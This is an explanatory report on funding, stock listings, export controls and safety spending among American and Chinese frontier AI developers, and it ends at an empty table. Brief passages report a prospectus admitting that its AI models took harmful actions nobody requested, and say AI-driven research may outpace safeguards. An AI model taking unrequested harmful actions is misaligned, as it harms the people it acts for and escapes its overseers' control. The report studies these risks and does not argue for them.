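# Competition between American and Chinese frontier AI developers: access to capital, stock market listings and talk of a race

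## The companies, their sources of money, and what is meant by a race

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. Almost all of these companies are American or Chinese. They compete for customers, researchers, computer chips and funding, and many politicians, journalists and developers describe this competition as a race between the two countries. A company that believes it is in a race may test its models less before release, or put off work on making them safe, because it expects its rivals not to wait. But a company with plenty of money might be able to afford this testing and safety work without slowing down. The outcome depends partly on who the companies are and who funds them.

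Five American and seven Chinese developers stand out. A company is "listed" if the public could buy its shares on a stock exchange in early December 2026.

| Developer (best-known models or products) | Country | Owner or main backers | Listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | US | A nonprofit foundation, Microsoft, SoftBank, other investors | No |
| Anthropic (Claude) | US | Seven co-founders (voting control); Amazon, Google | Yes |
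| Google DeepMind (Gemini) | US parent, London base | Alphabet, Google's parent | Through Alphabet |
| Meta (Llama) | US | Public shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg has voting control | Yes |
| SpaceX/xAI (Grok) | US | Elon Musk, public shareholders | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | Founder Liang Wenfeng; Tencent, the battery maker CATL, state-backed investors | No |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | China | Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, China Mobile | No |
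| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM) | China | Tencent, Meituan, state funds | Yes |
| MiniMax (Hailuo, Talkie) | China | Alibaba, Tencent, the game studio miHoYo | Yes |
| StepFun | China | Shanghai government funds, Tencent, Qiming Venture Partners | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | Public shareholders | Yes |
| ByteDance (Doubao) | China | Founders, staff, private investors | No |

Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance draw on money from older businesses, such as advertising and online shopping. SpaceX, which launches rockets and sells satellite internet, is a mixed case. The remaining seven began as AI companies and all eventually needed outside investors, though DeepSeek did without them until 2026.

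Owning part of a developer does not always bring a say in running it. Anthropic's co-founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, went further in the company's first outside funding round. Investors had to put their money into a partnership he manages, leave it there for five years and give up voting rights, according to Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* (2026). So shareholders at either company could not simply vote for faster or more cautious releases.

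### How money becomes a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, which a computer adjusts during training until the model produces useful text, code or images. The developer first needs compute, meaning chips and time on them, so it buys specialised processors, many of them from the American company Nvidia, or rents them in someone else's data centre. It also hires researchers, who test ideas on small training runs, and many of those ideas fail. The ideas that work go into the final training run, a single computation that can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Serving customers takes more compute, because the model must run again for each request. Training and serving can therefore compete for the same chips. When Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, demand strained the company's computing capacity, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files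 confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say* (2026).

Compute is the largest of these costs at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts the company's computing and infrastructure expenses at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, or 55% of revenue. A year earlier they were 201% of revenue, and investors had to cover the difference.

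Developers must also book much of this capacity years ahead, before they know how many customers they will have. The Tech Portal reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had committed to purchases and leases worth about $895.4 billion. Almost all of that will go on compute and the infrastructure around it, and $69.8 billion is due within a year. Some of the agreements depend on conditions such as how much capacity the supplier delivers, so the final bill could be smaller. The size of these commitments helps to explain why access to capital involves how fast the money comes, from whom and on what conditions, as well as how much a company can raise. Speed matters because a developer that has to wait a year for its money may lose the chips available now to a rival.

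The two Chinese developers that listed in January 2026, MiniMax and Z.ai, mostly rent their computing power. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, which examined both companies' prospectuses (the legal documents that disclose a company's accounts and risks before a listing), found that MiniMax has no training clusters of its own. Z.ai bought some hardware in 2022 and 2023, but by 2025 its five largest suppliers were all cloud providers. Renting requires less money at the start, but it leaves a developer exposed to whatever happens to its cloud providers.

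### Five sources of money

A parent company's profits are probably the easiest money for an AI developer to get. Alphabet can pay for Google DeepMind's chips out of what it earns from advertising, without issuing a prospectus or pitching to investors. But outsiders can rarely see how much of a parent's spending goes into models, which makes this funding harder to study.

Companies without a rich parent company usually start with private rounds, in which they sell new shares to investors they choose. The sums differ greatly between the two countries. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, while DeepSeek's first round raised $7.4 billion, about $3 billion of it from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to Outlook Business. DeepSeek has since raised nearly $16 billion more, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, which narrows the gap.

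A listing, or initial public offering (IPO), lets the public buy a company's shares. It can raise more money than all but the largest private rounds, but the company must disclose information about itself in a prospectus. In the United States the prospectus is part of Form S-1, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) preceded a listing that raised $81.3 billion in November. Chinese developers have mostly sought to list in Hong Kong. Caixin Global's *Cash-Hungry China AI Companies Turn to Hong Kong Listings* (2025) attributes this to the financial strain of heavy research spending, American technology restrictions and stiffer competition.

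Debt lets a company raise money without giving up ownership. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day of the listing that the company would like to borrow at some point. A long lease works much like a loan, because the supplier pays for the data centre now and the developer repays the supplier over years. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) describes two such contracts. Anthropic will spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion by 2029 with SpaceX's AI business, which is also its competitor. The SpaceX contract comes to about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. Where a contract fixes the payments, the developer owes them however few customers it has, which gives it a reason to hurry that is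 unrelated to China.

State-backed investors (funds or companies that a government controls) matter mainly on the Chinese side. Their influence need not be proportional to the money they invest. China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund put only about $150 million into DeepSeek's first round, roughly 2% of the total, yet Outlook Business reports that it alone kept voting rights and was exempt from the five-year lock-up. The state-controlled companies China Mobile and China Telecom invested in the later round, which Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reported from registration records.

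State money also carries risk. StepFun was preparing to list in Hong Kong and had decided to move its legal home back to China. The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* attributes the move to the company being "heavily backed by state capital". On 24 November 2026, the authorities announced a corruption investigation into Shanghai's party chief, Chen Jining, who had championed AI investment in the city. StepFun halted its listing plans shortly afterwards, according to Business Standard's *Chinese AI firms halt IPO plans after Shanghai party chief's downfall*. The securities regulator is reviewing technology investments linked to Chen. Reuters, which reported the story, says it has not established wrongdoing by StepFun or the other companies it names. Foreign governments also invest in Chinese AI companies. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority was the largest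 dollar investor in MiniMax's listing, with $65 million.

These categories overlap, which makes the totals hard to interpret. Amazon sells compute to Anthropic and also holds a stake in it worth more than $100 billion. The chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom bought Anthropic shares alongside the listing. Alibaba is an investor in Moonshot, which reportedly has an agreement to use roughly 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba (Leung, 2026, *Moonshot AI denies plans to file Hong Kong IPO in August*). When a supplier invests in its own customer, some of the money may come back as sales, in which case adding up every announced deal would overstate how much new capital the developer has.

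### Export controls and distillation

Knowing how much money each company has is not enough to judge the state of the competition, because the price of compute varies from place to place and the same amount of compute does not always produce the same gain in capability.

Export controls are American limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Until November 2026, a seller needed a US licence to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Chinese developers could still rent such chips abroad, for example in Malaysia. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close that route. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The National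 Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, reach that threshold, far fewer than Moonshot's reported 20,000. The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) predicts that it will hurt Chinese companies that train their models in overseas data centres.

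An extra billion dollars may buy a Chinese developer less compute, or worse compute, than it would buy an American developer. Chinese funding rounds may be small because investors are unwilling to put in more, or because, as an analyst quoted by Outlook Business argued, Chinese companies have no reason to match American budgets when they cannot buy the hardware.

To the extent that distillation works, however, a follower can stay close behind with much less money, and part of what the leader spends helps its competitors. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This still takes compute, but it saves much of the experimenting that the leader had to pay for. The Straits Times reports that senior US officials have alleged that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models and used restricted Nvidia chips.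 Moonshot disputes that distillation accounts for K3's performance.

### Three claims in one word

People who speak of an AI race may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often treated as evidence for the others.

The most modest meaning of "race" is that companies compete. They plainly do, and much of the competition is within one country. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) calls OpenAI and Anthropic "neck-and-neck competitors", and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI hurried to secure investors' commitments before Anthropic's shares went on sale. Commercial ties also cross the border. Moonshot has reportedly held talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting its model, and the American bank Goldman Sachs is working on its listing. In China, Tencent trains its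 own models and has a stake in all five of the start-ups in the table.

A much stronger claim is that the American and Chinese governments are each trying to be first to build decisive AI, meaning AI powerful enough to give its owner a lasting military or economic advantage. Rivalry between companies does not prove this. The evidence would have to come from what the governments plan, spend and forbid. Export controls show that Washington wants to hold Chinese developers back, but the reason could be a race to build decisive AI or ordinary caution about selling sensitive technology. Shanghai's investment funds show that the Chinese government wants a strong AI industry. However, ChinaTalk describes Beijing as careful not to stake too much of the country's economic future on unpredictable developments in AI, which suggests that it does not expect a single breakthrough to be decisive.

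The conclusion that one side must hurry is advice, and it does not follow from the existence of a contest, even one between governments. It also depends on the premises that arriving first brings a lasting advantage, that the rival would not slow down if one's own side did, and that the added risk of an accident is smaller than the risk of coming second. Distillation weakens the first premise, since a lead that others can copy within months is worth less. Someone who accepts all three premises might still think that a country with a comfortable lead should give up part of it to be more careful. The term "race framing" means describing AI development as a contest between nations that one side must win, so it covers both the governments' contest and the call to hurry.

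A developer can also feel obliged to hurry for reasons unrelated to competition between countries. Anthropic's nearest rivals are American. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the company's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Mowshowitz also understands from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept a general slowing of development only if the whole industry does.

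### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment is the money, staff, compute and time that a developer puts into making its models safe, plus any delay it accepts to do so. A developer's total is hard to find. Accounting rules require listed companies to report research spending, but not how much of it went to safety. OpenAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun are private and do not have to publish full accounts, and Alphabet and Meta do not report their AI laboratories' spending separately.

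The deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as safety spending, and two honest accountants could reach very different totals for the same company. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Guarding a model's files against theft protects the public as well as a trade secret. Anthropic has pledged $200 million towards studying AI's effects on economies and society, which is public-spirited but does not make any model safer.

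What remains is a set of proxies, each of which captures part of the effort:

- Staff: the number of people who work on safety. Job titles differ between companies, and a reorganisation can change the count without changing anybody's work.
- Compute: the share of chip time that goes to safety research and testing. As compute is so scarce, this would be a telling figure, but developers rarely disclose it.
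- Testing time: the days or weeks between the end of training and release. A shorter period may mean less care, or only faster tools.
- Published evaluations: the results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. These measure openness as well as effort, because a company can test a model and keep the results to itself.
- Delay accepted: a training run or release that the developer put off for the sake of safety.

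Delay is perhaps the most persuasive of the five kinds of evidence, because a developer that waits gives up revenue and lets others catch up. The Indian Express reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. But such cases are few, and the company itself usually supplies the explanation. A promise is weaker evidence than any of the five. ChinaTalk notes that Z.ai was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. That may indicate something about its intentions, but signing doesn't require a company to give anything up at the time.

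A company is also likely to describe its safety work differently to different audiences. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Investors might see such costs as bad news, whereas regulators and prospective employees might welcome them.

### From money to safety

The fear that competition for capital makes AI less safe is justified only if more money speeds up a developer's progress, that faster progress puts pressure on its rivals, and the pressure, or the language of a national race, leads them to invest less in safety than they otherwise would.

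Any of these links could be weak. Money may do little to speed up development where export controls limit what a developer can buy, or where distillation lets a follower benefit from another developer's spending. A developer may feel more pressure from its own bills than from a rival's progress. Money might also relieve pressure. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and a company with that much can delay a release more easily than one that is about to run out. Talk of a race could also be a cause of the spending as well as a response to it, because a developer that presents itself as its country's champion may find it easier to raise money.

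## What the companies' own accounts show

A developer with a large bank balance has room to be careful only if it has not already promised the money to suppliers. Four AI developers listed in 2026: Z.ai and MiniMax in Hong Kong in January, SpaceX in the United States in June, and Anthropic on the Nasdaq in November. Their prospectuses are probably the best evidence of what they earn, spend and owe, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. The figures still need some care, because half-year and quarterly figures in an American filing usually get a lighter review than audited annual accounts, and no two of these companies report quite the same costs.

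### Revenue and costs

An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue. A net loss also counts items such as interest, tax and changes in the value of a company's debts.

| Company and period | Revenue | Loss | A major cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27.3 million | $329 million (net) | Research: $227.5 million |
| SpaceX's AI business, first quarter of 2026 | $818 million | $2.47 billion (operating) | Capital spending: $7.72 billion |
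| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million (operating); $80.7 billion (net) | Compute and infrastructure: $8.95 billion |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $567 million (operating); $23.29 billion (net) | Short-term compute contracts: $5 billion |

Z.ai's losses have grown much faster than its sales. Revenue rose from 57.4 million yuan in 2022 to 312.4 million in 2024, while the net loss rose from 143.7 million yuan to almost 3 billion, according to figures that uSMART, a Hong Kong broker, took from the prospectus. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent more than eight times as much on research as it received from customers, based on dollar figures from Caixin Global (2025).

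The Chinese state is a customer of Z.ai as well as an investor. ChinaTalk found that in the first nine months of 2025, telecommunications companies and other public-sector clients provided 43% of the company's revenue from installing models on customers' own computers. MiniMax relies more on consumers. Its largest source of revenue is the AI companion app Talkie, whose average customer spent about $5 over the same nine months.

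Anthropic is far larger than Z.ai. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The fairest comparison is for the first half of 2025, because both companies have published figures for that period. Anthropic's revenue was $1.16 billion, about 42 times Z.ai's, and it spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, about ten times Z.ai's total research spending. A year later, Anthropic's half-year revenue was 14 times higher.

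This growth has not made Anthropic reliably profitable. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and then an operating loss in the third, although revenue rose by 47%. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the loss to compute the company bought under short-term commitments.

SpaceX's AI business, which includes the social network X, spends several times what it earns. In 2025 it had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.36 billion, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). It also accounted for $12.7 billion of the $20.7 billion SpaceX spent on capital investment, meaning long-lived assets such as data centres and rockets. Its share of that spending rose to 76% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Nepal Samaj's *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control*. SpaceX's cash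 fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in those three months, and the company had $29.1 billion of debt, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. At that rate the cash would have lasted a little over five months. SpaceX therefore needed new money in June more urgently than Anthropic, which had $131.8 billion in hand before its own listing.

Anthropic's rent should soon improve SpaceX's results. The full monthly fee of about $3.1 billion is almost four times what the AI business earned in the whole first quarter. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* treats this deal as the strongest evidence that SpaceX's AI plans have commercial substance, but the deal is evidence of demand for SpaceX's data centres, not for Grok.

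SpaceX's and Anthropic's operating losses are hard to compare. SpaceX builds data centres, and accounting rules spread the cost over the years it uses them. Anthropic mostly rents computing power and generally records the cost as it uses it, so much of what it has promised to pay in later years does not yet appear in its operating loss.

### The $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was more than a hundred times its operating loss. Most of the difference comes from convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes $72.4 billion of the net loss to the rising value of these notes and similar instruments.

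Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and may swap the loan for 1% of its shares. While the company is worth $100 billion, those shares are worth $1 billion, about the same as the loan. If the company's value doubles, the shares are worth $2 billion. The company records the loan as a debt at its current value, so the debt grows by $1 billion and the company reports a loss of $1 billion. The other shareholders bear a cost, since the lender can get its shares for less than they are worth, but the company has as much cash to spend on chips and staff as before.

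Anthropic's charge has grown along with its valuation, from $1 billion in 2023 to $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025. Mowshowitz quotes figures showing that the company had accumulated a deficit of $132.9 billion by June 2026, of which these changes in value made up $113.2 billion. Other losses came to almost $20 billion, only about 15% of the total. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, the company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

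The notes explain only part of the gap. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* reports another $8.76 billion under "other expenses", which the filing's summary pages do not explain. Other income, perhaps interest on the cash, must have offset some of these expenses.

Net losses are therefore a poor guide to which developer is spending fastest. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was about 245 times Z.ai's for the first half of 2025, but most of it came from a charge on Anthropic's notes, which grew as investors valued the company more highly. A developer whose valuation fell could report a gain on its notes while its business got worse. The charge stops once investors have swapped their notes for shares, so Anthropic's net loss will probably shrink after the listing whatever happens to its spending.

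Operating losses are a better guide, though companies also publish "adjusted" versions that leave out some costs. For the same half-year, Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss*, an adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion.

### How long the listing money lasts

Dividing a listing's proceeds by a monthly cost gives a rough measure of what the listing provides a developer. Z.ai raised about $557 million, which the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) rounds to $560 million. Anthropic's offering raised $81.3 billion, but part of that went to existing holders who sold shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts their part at 23.6 million shares, which matches the 3.4 million that each of the seven co-founders intended to sell, according to Mint's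 *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. At the final price of $83, these shares were worth almost $2 billion. If the founders sold no more than planned, the company received about $79.4 billion before fees.

| Developer | Raised in the listing | Monthly cost | Money lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | $557 million | Research, first half of 2025: $37.9 million | 15 months |
| SpaceX | $75 billion | AI capital spending, first quarter of 2026: $2.57 billion | 29 months |
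| Anthropic | $79.4 billion | Compute and infrastructure, first half of 2026: $1.49 billion | 53 months |
| Anthropic | $79.4 billion | Purchases and leases due in the year from October 2026: $5.89 billion | 13 months |

The same money would last Anthropic more than four years at its earlier rate of spending, but little more than one year if it had to cover the payments the company has agreed to make. The shorter estimate is closer to its present position. In the third quarter, its short-term contracts alone cost about $1.7 billion a month, more than its monthly bill for all compute in the first half of the year.

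The rows are not directly comparable. Z.ai's research costs include researchers' pay but not the cost of serving customers, while Anthropic's compute costs include serving customers but not pay. SpaceX's capital spending buys equipment that will last for years, and the money from its listing must also fund rockets and satellites. Z.ai's cost figures date from at least six months before its listing, and it has probably spent more since.

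The most important omission is revenue. Anthropic's revenue was about $5.65 billion a month in the third quarter, nearly as much as the $5.89 billion a month due for compute. It can therefore pay for much of its near-term compute out of sales, although it must also cover staff and other bills. Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2025 would have covered only 12% of its research spending, so its research depended almost entirely on investors.

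The prospectus of Knowledge Atlas Technology, Z.ai's legal name, assigns about 70% of the listing's proceeds, or HK$2.9 billion, to research on general-purpose models between 2026 and 2028. About 10% is for business partnerships and investments, and another 10% is for working capital. Spread over three years, the research portion comes to roughly $10 million a month, a little over a quarter of what Z.ai was already spending in early 2025, so the listing could not pay for the company's research by itself.

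MiniMax expected its Hong Kong listing to raise about $490 million after costs and planned to spend around 90% of that on research, according to *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* (Liao, 2025). The listing raised HK$4.8 billion (about $615 million) before costs, the law firm Maples Group reports. Six months later, MiniMax sold another 35.6 million shares to selected investors for HK$9.54 billion (about $1.2 billion), twice what it had raised in January, according to a summary of its exchange filing by Public Technologies. Being able to sell more shares later may be worth more to a developer than the listing itself, and a calculation based only on the first sale leaves this out.

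### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's commitments are now so large that their terms matter more than the total. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that an amendment of 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027 and some payments running to 2045. *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), from the investor newsletter AdValorem, reports that $213.8 billion of the earlier $895.4 billion total related to agreements that Anthropic could end or that depended on conditions. Mint counts a further $150 billion to $175 billion in agreements without a fixed dollar amount.

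Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage". Its customers, though, mostly pay for what they use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could therefore leave it short of cash and increase the risk of default.

This mismatch makes it expensive to delay a release. If Anthropic held back a new model for three months, it might lose sales to competitors while still owing most of its rent. But it could afford the delay. Three months of the payments due come to about $17.7 billion, and Anthropic has had access to roughly $237 billion from its earlier cash, the listing and a $26 billion sale of shares to business partners. These figures make it hard to argue that the company cannot wait for a safety test, at least in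 the next year or two. The argument would be stronger for a developer with SpaceX's cash position before its listing, or for Anthropic if its sales stopped growing while its commitments kept rising.

### Safety in the prospectuses

These companies' published cost breakdowns do not list safety spending separately. Anthropic's sales, marketing and partnership costs rose from $120 million in the first half of 2025 to $3.17 billion a year later, according to Asianet Newsable, but no comparable figure has emerged for safety. The Chinese developers' plans for spending their proceeds use categories such as research and working capital, and safety work would presumably fall under research.

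The risk factors section of a prospectus must list whatever could harm the company's investors. Anthropic lists 88 risks. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that they fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's original filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's. Companies have a legal motive to list every danger they can think of, because investors who were warned will find it harder to sue. Jay Ritter, a finance professor interviewed in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, points out that long lists are common. The number of pages is therefore weak evidence of how much a company cares about safety. The content is somewhat better evidence because it shows which dangers the company was willing to put in writing.

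The first risk Anthropic lists in its filing is that its models, which have taken harmful actions nobody requested, may do so again. Anthropic also warns that AI's contribution to AI research could push progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company is asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. That seems a fair description, but Anthropic is warning shareholders that they may lose money if it goes too fast, without committing to slow down. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it covers existential risk only briefly and makes the problem of controlling AI sound like ordinary engineering.

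In its risk factors, Anthropic warns that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave dangers that its own precautions cannot remove. It also warns that a serious accident at another developer could bring public anger and strict regulation on the whole industry. This second risk gives Anthropic a commercial reason to want its rivals to be careful, though not necessarily to be more careful itself.

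The companies mention China mainly as a threat to security and supply. Anthropic says a Chinese state-sponsored group used its coding tool in September 2025 to try to break into about 30 organisations, and it warns that tensions with China could interrupt the supply of chips from Taiwan. In the passages the press has reported, competition with any rival company, Chinese or not, could weaken safety.

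Anthropic estimates in the filing that between 5% and 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. For the first nine months of the year, that would be between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Mint thinks these customers probably include other AI laboratories that were distilling Claude. If Mint is right, Anthropic has been earning money from laboratories that are eroding its lead, and shutting them out would reduce its reported growth.

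Anthropic warns investors that AI may become too powerful too soon, but ChinaTalk mentions no warning in the Z.ai or MiniMax prospectus that AI could be catastrophic for humanity. In ChinaTalk's reading, Z.ai presents itself as the only major Chinese AI company that cares deeply about safety as other countries understand it. It also describes five stages in the development of language models and warns investors that it cannot guarantee reaching the last, which is consciousness. MiniMax looks forward to a time when everyone has an AI companion. It acknowledges that misuse of companions could create legal trouble, and that courts might interpret open-source software licences in ways that restrict its business.

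This contrast may have little to do with nationality. American companies face a greater threat of shareholder lawsuits, and Anthropic has built much of its reputation on talking about danger. Anthropic also published its prospectus about ten months after the Chinese companies published theirs, and it cites recent cybersecurity incidents, as Hindustan Times notes. SpaceX is also American, and its list of risks was less than half as long as Anthropic's, even though its business includes rocket launches as well as AI.

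### Who controls the listed companies

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of other people the company affects and with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This structure legally protects directors who accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but it does not specify how much profit they should give up.

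Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a narrow majority of the votes on general matters, including the election of only three of the seven directors. Four founders are enough to decide an ordinary question, according to Mint, and a founder keeps a say until they have sold or given away 98% of the stock they held at the listing. A founder could therefore help run the company with very little money at stake. That might make it easier to put safety ahead of the share price, but it also means investors have little power over founders who make bad decisions.

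The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors, a majority of the board. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and their expertise includes AI safety, national security and public policy. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together, and that it is more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The trust could probably resist pressure from outside shareholders, but it is less clear that it could stop a release that both the founders and the staff wanted. Amazon and Google have even less formal power despite their large stakes, because their shares carry no votes on most matters.

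The cover of MiniMax's prospectus describes the company as "controlled through weighted voting rights". Its class A shares carry one vote each and its class B shares carry more. After the July share sale, class B made up about 81 million of the company's 349 million shares, or 23%. Hong Kong's listing rules allow up to ten votes per class B share, and at that maximum the class B holders would have about 75% of the votes. Z.ai is an ordinary joint stock company established in China, and its prospectus cover has no such description, so its votes should be proportional to shares. The state funds that own part of Z.ai therefore have a more direct say than a similar stake in MiniMax would give them. The government can also influence either company without a shareholder vote, because it is a regulator, a customer and a source of grants.

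Investors who cannot outvote a founder can still sell their shares, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and makes shares less attractive as pay. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, according to The Tech Portal, so many of the people who build and test its models now have a personal reason to watch the price.

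## Funding rounds, listings and government limits on investment

A developer whose shares are expensive can raise a given sum by selling a smaller stake. Investors paid fast-rising prices for AI developers' shares in the first half of 2026, but by November they had become much more selective. Over the same period, the American and Chinese governments tightened, or proposed to tighten, limits on American investment in Chinese developers.

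### The deals of 2026

| When | Developer | Deal | Raised | Valuation of the whole company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Z.ai | Hong Kong listing | $557 million | $6.7 billion |
| May | Anthropic | Private round | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| June | SpaceX | US listing | $75 billion | About $1.75 trillion |
| June | DeepSeek | Private round | $7.4 billion | Over $50 billion |
| October | DeepSeek | Private round | About $15 billion | About $74 billion before the round closed |
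| November | Anthropic | Nasdaq listing and private placement | $119.5 billion | About $1.5 trillion |
| Open in December | OpenAI | Private round | Up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion (target) |
| Planned for early 2027 | Moonshot | Hong Kong listing | Up to $5 billion | About $50 billion (last private round) |

Z.ai began trading on 8 January, and MiniMax followed within days. Z.ai charged HK$116.20 a share, and 11 cornerstone investors took nearly 70% of the offering, according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). Cornerstone investors agree to buy before the public sale opens in return for a guaranteed allocation, so Z.ai had buyers for most of the offering regardless of public demand.

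DeepSeek turned to outside investors late. It did so to keep its researchers, whom rival start-ups were trying to hire, according to China Money Network (2026). It offered them stock options, which are easier to value once outsiders have paid a known price for the shares. The second round ran from July to October. DeepSeek raised its target from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and ended with about 100 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. CATL and Tencent were among the largest investors. Other investors included the carmaker Geely and Stony Creek Capital, a private-equity firm that specialises in semiconductors, according to Mint.

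DeepSeek's two rounds come to roughly $22 billion, less than a fifth of what Anthropic raised in its November sale. But DeepSeek had no outside money at the start of the year, and it nearly doubled its original target because investors wanted to put in more. A shortage of willing investors probably did not limit its spending in the autumn of 2026.

Moonshot's valuation rose almost as fast. In July the company was completing a round that valued it at more than $30 billion. By October it was valued at $50 billion, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO after $50 billion valuation* (2026).

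OpenAI was the largest developer to put off a listing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would not hurry to go public until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026). Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in an interview quoted in Business Today's *2026 public debut* (2026), and mentioned the work that safety and alignment would require. He already had a commercial reason to wait in June, when Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that he was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion.

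OpenAI's later fundraising does not settle which reason mattered more. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors were less interested than it expected, so it cut the target to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The lower valuation is still above the $1 trillion that Altman reportedly wanted in June, which slightly favours the safety explanation. But a company that struggles to raise money from private investors also has good reason to avoid a stock market listing.

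Postponing a listing is weak evidence of safety investment. OpenAI could still train models and raise money, and it had secured $11 billion of new private funding by early November. It also temporarily avoided publishing the kind of accounts that Anthropic had to publish.

### What Anthropic raised

Press reports put Anthropic's November fundraising at $81.3 billion, $93.5 billion, $107.3 billion or $119.5 billion. All four figures are correct because they include different parts of the sale, in which every share sold for $83.

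| Part of the sale | Shares | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
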